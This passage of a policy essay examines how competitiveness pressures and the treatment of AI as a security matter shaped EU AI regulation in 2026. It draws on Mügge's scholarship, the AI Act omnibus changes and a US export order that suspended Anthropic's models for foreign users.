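In other places they went further than the Commission, which had said its proposal would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates. The final law narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk, to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would meet this definition, but software that only makes the lift run more efficiently would not. The law also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, although the Commission can add AI requirements through the separate machinery regulation.

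Even the postponement has lasting effects. CV-sorting software that an employer installs in early 2027 could escape the high-risk rules for years because of the exception for systems already in use. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the start.

Most of the Act survived, including the earlier bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the main requirements for high-risk systems. The AI Office gained the power to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The new ban on sexual deepfakes shows that legislators who worry about competitiveness can still tighten rules. By Mügge's criteria, the ban probably does little economic harm, because few European firms depend on such images for growth.

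### Who wanted the changes?

Some of the pressure came from industry. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE says it had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. It wanted the delay partly to give legislators time to assess whether the Act works and where to change it, which would also give industry a chance to seek further revisions.

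European governments were divided over delaying the AI Act. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes leaders who called for a pause because they feared that the US would leave Europe behind, and several governments that thought the timetable unrealistic. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Cabinet supports Digital Omnibus, but puts the brakes on postponing AI Act* (2025), the Dutch cabinet supported simplifying the rules but rejected any further postponement, which it said would create more uncertainty for businesses.

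Heesen and Ekstrand (2025), in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act*, write that the delay followed intense pressure from tech companies and the Trump administration. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that unready standards were not the only reason, and that some in the Commission and member states supported the outside pressure. Some of its evidence is weak. It cites an American official's complaint about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, but he made it in April 2026, five months after the Commission proposed the delay. None of these accounts mentions pressure from China, which appears in European debates mostly as a rival to catch up with.

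Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, since companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing how. But the Commission also wanted to weaken the duty to train staff and stop registering some systems, which missing standards don't explain. It justified those changes by citing the burden on business. This supports Mügge's claim, although a general wish to cut paperwork could have led to the same changes as fear of competition from the US and China.

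Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) puts more weight on the race, describing the fear of missing out on AI as a major force behind the Commission's agenda. If the aim was to catch up, though, the direct savings were tiny, as even the higher estimate is less than a third of one per cent of the 150 billion euros that European industrial companies pledged to invest in AI around the Paris summit in February 2025. Greater legal certainty may be worth more to companies, but the Commission did not estimate its value.

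Mügge and Saari (2025) had described the change of direction in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, nine months before the proposal. They asked whether the EU was capitulating to the US or deliberately adapting its rules to help European companies. They thought looser rules might be an offer meant to draw European firms into a new industrial policy. At that point, they wrote, officials were creating "flexibility" in the AI Act without changing its wording, but the Omnibus changed the wording as well.

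But Mügge and Saari did not attribute every retreat to competition. The Commission had just shelved the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, which they saw mainly as a failure to gather enough support. Even some supporters of strict rules had become disillusioned by how hard it was to enforce complex laws with limited resources. Mügge and Saari counted this inertia as a third force in EU policy, alongside advocates of competitiveness, who want deregulation, and advocates of digital sovereignty, who want Europe to rely less on US firms.

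Lancieri and colleagues place more emphasis on strategy. They argue that governments use AI regulation, privacy law and intellectual property to promote national interests. Both governments and companies have to weigh regulatory arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between jurisdictions, against fragmentation, where companies face different rules in each market. A government that loosens its rules may therefore be trying to attract investment, and a company that warns of lost competitiveness may be trying to shape the law.

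They expect these pressures to encourage groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, much as Mügge recommends. But they also think conflicting interests will push countries towards isolation. If they are right, the EU can't count on partners to relieve the pressure on its rules.

### The case for keeping up

Mügge's critics can reply that weak technology is a bigger threat to European rules than the wish to keep up with the US and China. Draghi's diagnosis supports this indirectly, because a less productive economy has less money for the welfare that Mügge wants to protect. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by eight researchers, investors and think-tank staff, goes much further. In it, Europe falls behind in AI, and by 2031 American and Chinese buyers are bidding for what remains of its industry and it has almost no geopolitical influence left.

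The scenario, published in June 2026, has Europe losing access to the most advanced models in 2029. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its best models for users outside the US. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario, and Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute. Negele separates competitiveness, meaning how much value Europe creates, from sovereignty, meaning whether someone else can "pull the rug" from under it. He wants far more computing power in Europe, even if American companies build it, because Europe could threaten to shut it down if the US cut off access to models.

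Kaltheuner also worries about dependence but disagrees with the scenario's remedy, which is for Europe to host about 15 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031. Kaltheuner says this would require as much extra electricity as Germany consumed in 2024. The recommendation also assumes that larger models will keep getting better, that rivals won't be able to catch up with the leaders, and that the most advanced models will earn most of the profits. Models have kept improving rapidly, so the economic assumptions are now the more doubtful ones. Europe could do without the most advanced models if several companies offer much cheaper ones that are almost as good.

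Mügge could accept much of the scenario's diagnosis, since he too links dependence on foreign technology to regulatory concessions. The disagreement is over whether looser rules would reduce that dependence, and *Europe 2031* offers limited support for this. Negele wants to make it as easy as possible to build companies in Europe, but his main concern is a shortage of computing power, which a later deadline for CV-sorting software would not fix. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) argues that the EU should invest more and build its own digital infrastructure, and warns that deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms.

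Mügge's call for investment in European technology is in slight tension with his criticism of the AI race. The AI Now Institute notes that fears of losing ground to Japan and the US led to similar calls for high-tech investment in the 1970s and 1980s. Mügge's two positions are compatible if the goal is independence. A European hospital or tax office can run on a model that isn't the world's best, as long as it is good enough and no foreign government can switch it off.

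Companies that need customers find it harder to stay out of the race. Kaltheuner gives the example of DeepL, a translation company in Cologne. DeepL trained its own models and ran them on European servers, but it recently signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business because that was the best way to serve customers worldwide. Public bodies could keep such companies in business by agreeing to buy European products, as some advocates of digital sovereignty want.

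Investment also fits the jurisdictional sovereignty that Mügge criticised in 2024, which puts governments and European companies on the same side. To serve citizens as well, governments could attach conditions to the money, for instance on energy use or the treatment of workers who label training data. Each condition would add costs that American or Chinese rivals might not face, so the companies would have the same reason as before to ask for looser rules.

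## What changes when AI is treated as a matter of security?

Competition for customers and investment gives governments economic reasons to loosen their rules on AI, and security concerns give them other reasons to change those rules. In *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, Mügge asks how security concerns affect the EU, which depends on regulation more than most powers do. "Securitization" means coming to see and govern something as a security matter. Mügge wrote the article in 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still debating the draft AI Act, and he considered the fight over AI undecided.

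### How AI becomes a security matter

Mügge starts from the claim that a technology's importance for security is not fixed. People decide whether to treat it as a threat, a weak point or a means of defence, and they can change their minds even if the technology stays the same. He doesn't dismiss the dangers as imaginary, since repeated cyber-attacks have made worries about digital infrastructure plausible. But treating a technology as a security matter puts security ahead of other concerns, such as individual rights or economic gain, and that choice is open to dispute.

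Mügge places digital technologies on a scale, and AI can turn up anywhere on it. Devices built for security, such as armed drones, are at one end. Products with other purposes that security services can also use, such as cameras and payment networks, are in the middle. Systems like energy grids, which governments protect because an attack would do so much damage, are at the far end.

AI, like nuclear power, has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear power's two main uses, as an energy source and a weapon, have stayed the same for decades, but AI has so many uses, with more to come, that officials can't easily sort the harmless from the dangerous. Mügge thinks this difficulty encourages a logic of "in case of doubt, securitize". Officials also rely on developers to tell them what AI can do, so companies can sell governments technology they don't need or push for unnecessary rules.

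This argument is hard to reconcile with Mügge's 2021 article, in which he wrote that rules for Twitter's algorithms or automated loan approval "are not security-relevant at all". If security relevance is a political decision, no use of AI is permanently exempt. A government worried about foreign propaganda could easily treat Twitter's algorithms as a security matter. Mügge's advice to cooperate "à la carte" depends on keeping such uses apart from military ones, so a broad enough security label would undermine that advice even where the two kinds of use rely on separate products.

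### What happens to cooperation

When governments treat regulation as an economic matter, they can cooperate because both sides gain. If two countries align their rules on medical software, companies in both can sell more. Once the same software counts as a security matter, each government also asks which side gains more, because the other might use an advantage against it. International relations scholars call this a concern with relative gains. Mügge expects governments to share technology more reluctantly, which slows innovation, and to cooperate mainly with existing allies. They can also use other countries' dependence as a weapon, as they did when they punished Russia and Iran through the SWIFT banking network.

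Treating AI as a matter of security weakens the market power behind the EU's Brussels effect, because a large market counts for less against military and cyber power. Mügge points out that governments took Russia's cyber capabilities seriously even before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although Russia matters little as a buyer or supplier of digital technology. Market access also becomes harder to use as a bargaining tool. If security concerns determine which foreign companies may sell AI in Europe, the Commission can't freely offer access in return for concessions on other issues.

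Mügge expects bodies such as NATO to gain influence over questions that the European Commission used to handle largely alone. A security alliance with the US on AI would mean far-reaching common rules, which he thinks would "smother" any European attempt to regulate very differently. It would also be an argument against global agreements that let knowledge flow freely to adversaries.

But treating AI as a security matter can strengthen the EU relative to its member states. National governments have been reluctant to give the EU military powers, but it already has extensive powers over trade and product rules. When those rules become instruments of security policy, the EU gains a say in that policy. Fear of an arms race can also make governments keener on multilateral agreements. Mügge therefore leaves open what the net effect on Europe's position in the world will be.

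The Commission had tried to avoid the problem by leaving military AI out of its draft AI Act. Mügge thought this was "to no avail", because the same technology has civilian and military uses and advocates of a technology alliance wanted the alliance to cover more than weapons. The exclusion limits what the Act regulates, but it can't stop another government from treating a civilian model as a security risk. The draft also took security into account, since it proposed to ban most facial recognition by public authorities in public spaces but made exceptions for law enforcement.

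### The case for a transatlantic alliance

In 2021, Mügge found the argument for a US-led alliance in the final report of the US National Security Commission on AI. By his account, the report described a race between the US and China that would leave the loser vulnerable to the winner's AI. In his reading, this meant Europeans should take the "passenger seat" in the alliance and let Washington and Silicon Valley steer. Mügge is a critic of such an alliance, while its supporters describe it as a partnership that protects both sides.

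The Washington think tank CEPA argued in a 2023 series, *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*, that the EU writes technology rules without properly checking their effect on security. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, makes Apple open up its app store and requires large messaging services to work with others. CEPA feared these requirements could let in Russian and Chinese actors. In the series' piece on AI, Ylli Bajraktari and Lauren Naniche warned that China would win if the US and the EU didn't work together.

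CEPA's best example is Ukraine, where Microsoft and other Western companies had already protected government data by spreading it outside the country when Russian missiles hit the government's data centre. A government that insisted on keeping all its data at home would have been more exposed. Chmura (2026), in *European Tech Sovereignty and the Security Risks of Decoupling*, warns that European militaries and critical services run on American software and cloud computing, so a rapid break could leave gaps in their capabilities.

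These are good arguments for defending networks together and coordinating export controls, but weaker ones for common rules on everything. The US and the EU can restrict chip sales to China without agreeing on how employers may use CV-sorting software. The Ukrainian example also depends on the companies and their home government wanting to help.

By 2025, Mügge was describing the United States, the EU's ally, as a source of insecurity. According to CEMES's *EU AI-policy*, the announcement of a keynote lecture he gave in Copenhagen, politicians in Brussels saw dependence on American AI as a vulnerability, especially given how volatile US politics had become. But European firms needed American hardware and funding to keep progressing. Mügge also asked whether the choice between sovereignty and alliance was crowding out a public debate about what kind of AI future people want.

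### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the US, including the company's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

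The government issued the order as an export control under national security powers, but gave no details of the danger in its letter. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company, which had a commercial interest in playing down the risk, said the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

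The restrictions ended in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department first let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

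This fits Mügge's claim that deciding what counts as a security matter is political, because the government and the company disagreed about whether the technique justified a recall. But the concern also had a basis in the technology, since Anthropic itself had announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The government decided that this concern outweighed the interests of everyone using the models.

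The order is better evidence for Mügge's claim about market size than anything in the 2023 article. The EU's market power didn't help, because Anthropic wanted to sell in Europe but the US government stopped it. Leaving military AI out of the AI Act made no difference either, because Fable was a commercial product.

### Access before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. The executive order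 says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Two think tanks with different politics concluded that the framework amounts to licensing anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July, and in August it reportedly finalised the framework but declined to publish it.

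This makes Europe a rule-taker in a way that Mügge's framework didn't account for, since it mostly applied that role to small markets. The EU can still apply the AI Act to an American model once it reaches Europe, but the US government can influence when that happens and who gets the model first, using criteria it hasn't published. The executive order doesn't mention allies or give them any part in these decisions.

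### Did allies move closer?

Mügge expected securitization to push the EU and the US together, but the June order put Dutch and Chinese users in the same category, with no exemption for NATO allies. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the Commission's objection two days later. In Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, calls Europe a "trusted partner" and says the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". She was asking for both closer cooperation with the US and less dependence on it, the conflict Mügge had described in Copenhagen.

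Mügge allows for this outcome in the 2023 article, where he notes that securitization can lead governments to reassert unilateral control over regulation. But he says much less about it than about alliances, and he equates the "successful securitization" of AI with a security-inspired alliance between the EU and the US. In June, Washington treated AI as a security matter without treating Europe as an ally. This was a single order that also cut off Americans and lasted less than three weeks, so it is limited evidence of a lasting policy, and the US could still exempt allies next time. The framework for access before release may last longer, and it also leaves the decisions to Washington.

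His prediction that a separate European approach would become harder to sustain also needs qualifying. Security was an argument for following the US in 2021, but after June the European Commission used it as an argument for independence. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, the Commission complains that access to the most advanced capabilities often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". It promises an EU capacity to evaluate models, planned for 2027, and guidance on how developers can give European organizations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The guidance should include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model, but it creates no new duties for developers.

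The plan supports Mügge's view that securitization strengthens the EU relative to its member states. The Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would write the access criteria and coordinate testing across Europe. His expectation about NATO has less support, since the US Commerce Department and the NSA gained the most influence in June.

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, call the episode part of the "geopolitical securitization of AI". They argue that European leaders confuse the power to make rules with the power to shape technology, and that Europe has little to retaliate with. The Parliament Magazine's *How the EU became a digital colony* mentions that Europe could restrict exports to the US from ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on advanced lithography machines for making chips. However, Europe needs American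 hardware, so it could suffer badly if the US retaliated. It would also act slowly, because the EU needs a consensus among 27 governments on export controls, as CEPA noted in 2023, while the US can impose them quickly and alone.

The events of June 2026 didn't change European law, so they are only indirect evidence that treating AI as a security matter reduces the EU's freedom to choose its own rules. But before ordering an American company to withdraw a dangerous model, the Commission now has to consider whether the US government might withhold the next one in response. Such retaliation remains hypothetical, because the US government cited national security in June, not European regulation.

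Some European politicians who resent the dependence still want to work with others. In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky says Europe is becoming a "digital colony between two AI empires" and calls for a smart strategy of cooperation. Sevenard and Cook report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the episode with G7 leaders over lunch. Virkkunen's later push for a global AI pact is the kind of multilateral effort Mügge thought securitization could encourage. But any pact that guaranteed allies access to the best models would require the US to give up some of the control it had just claimed.
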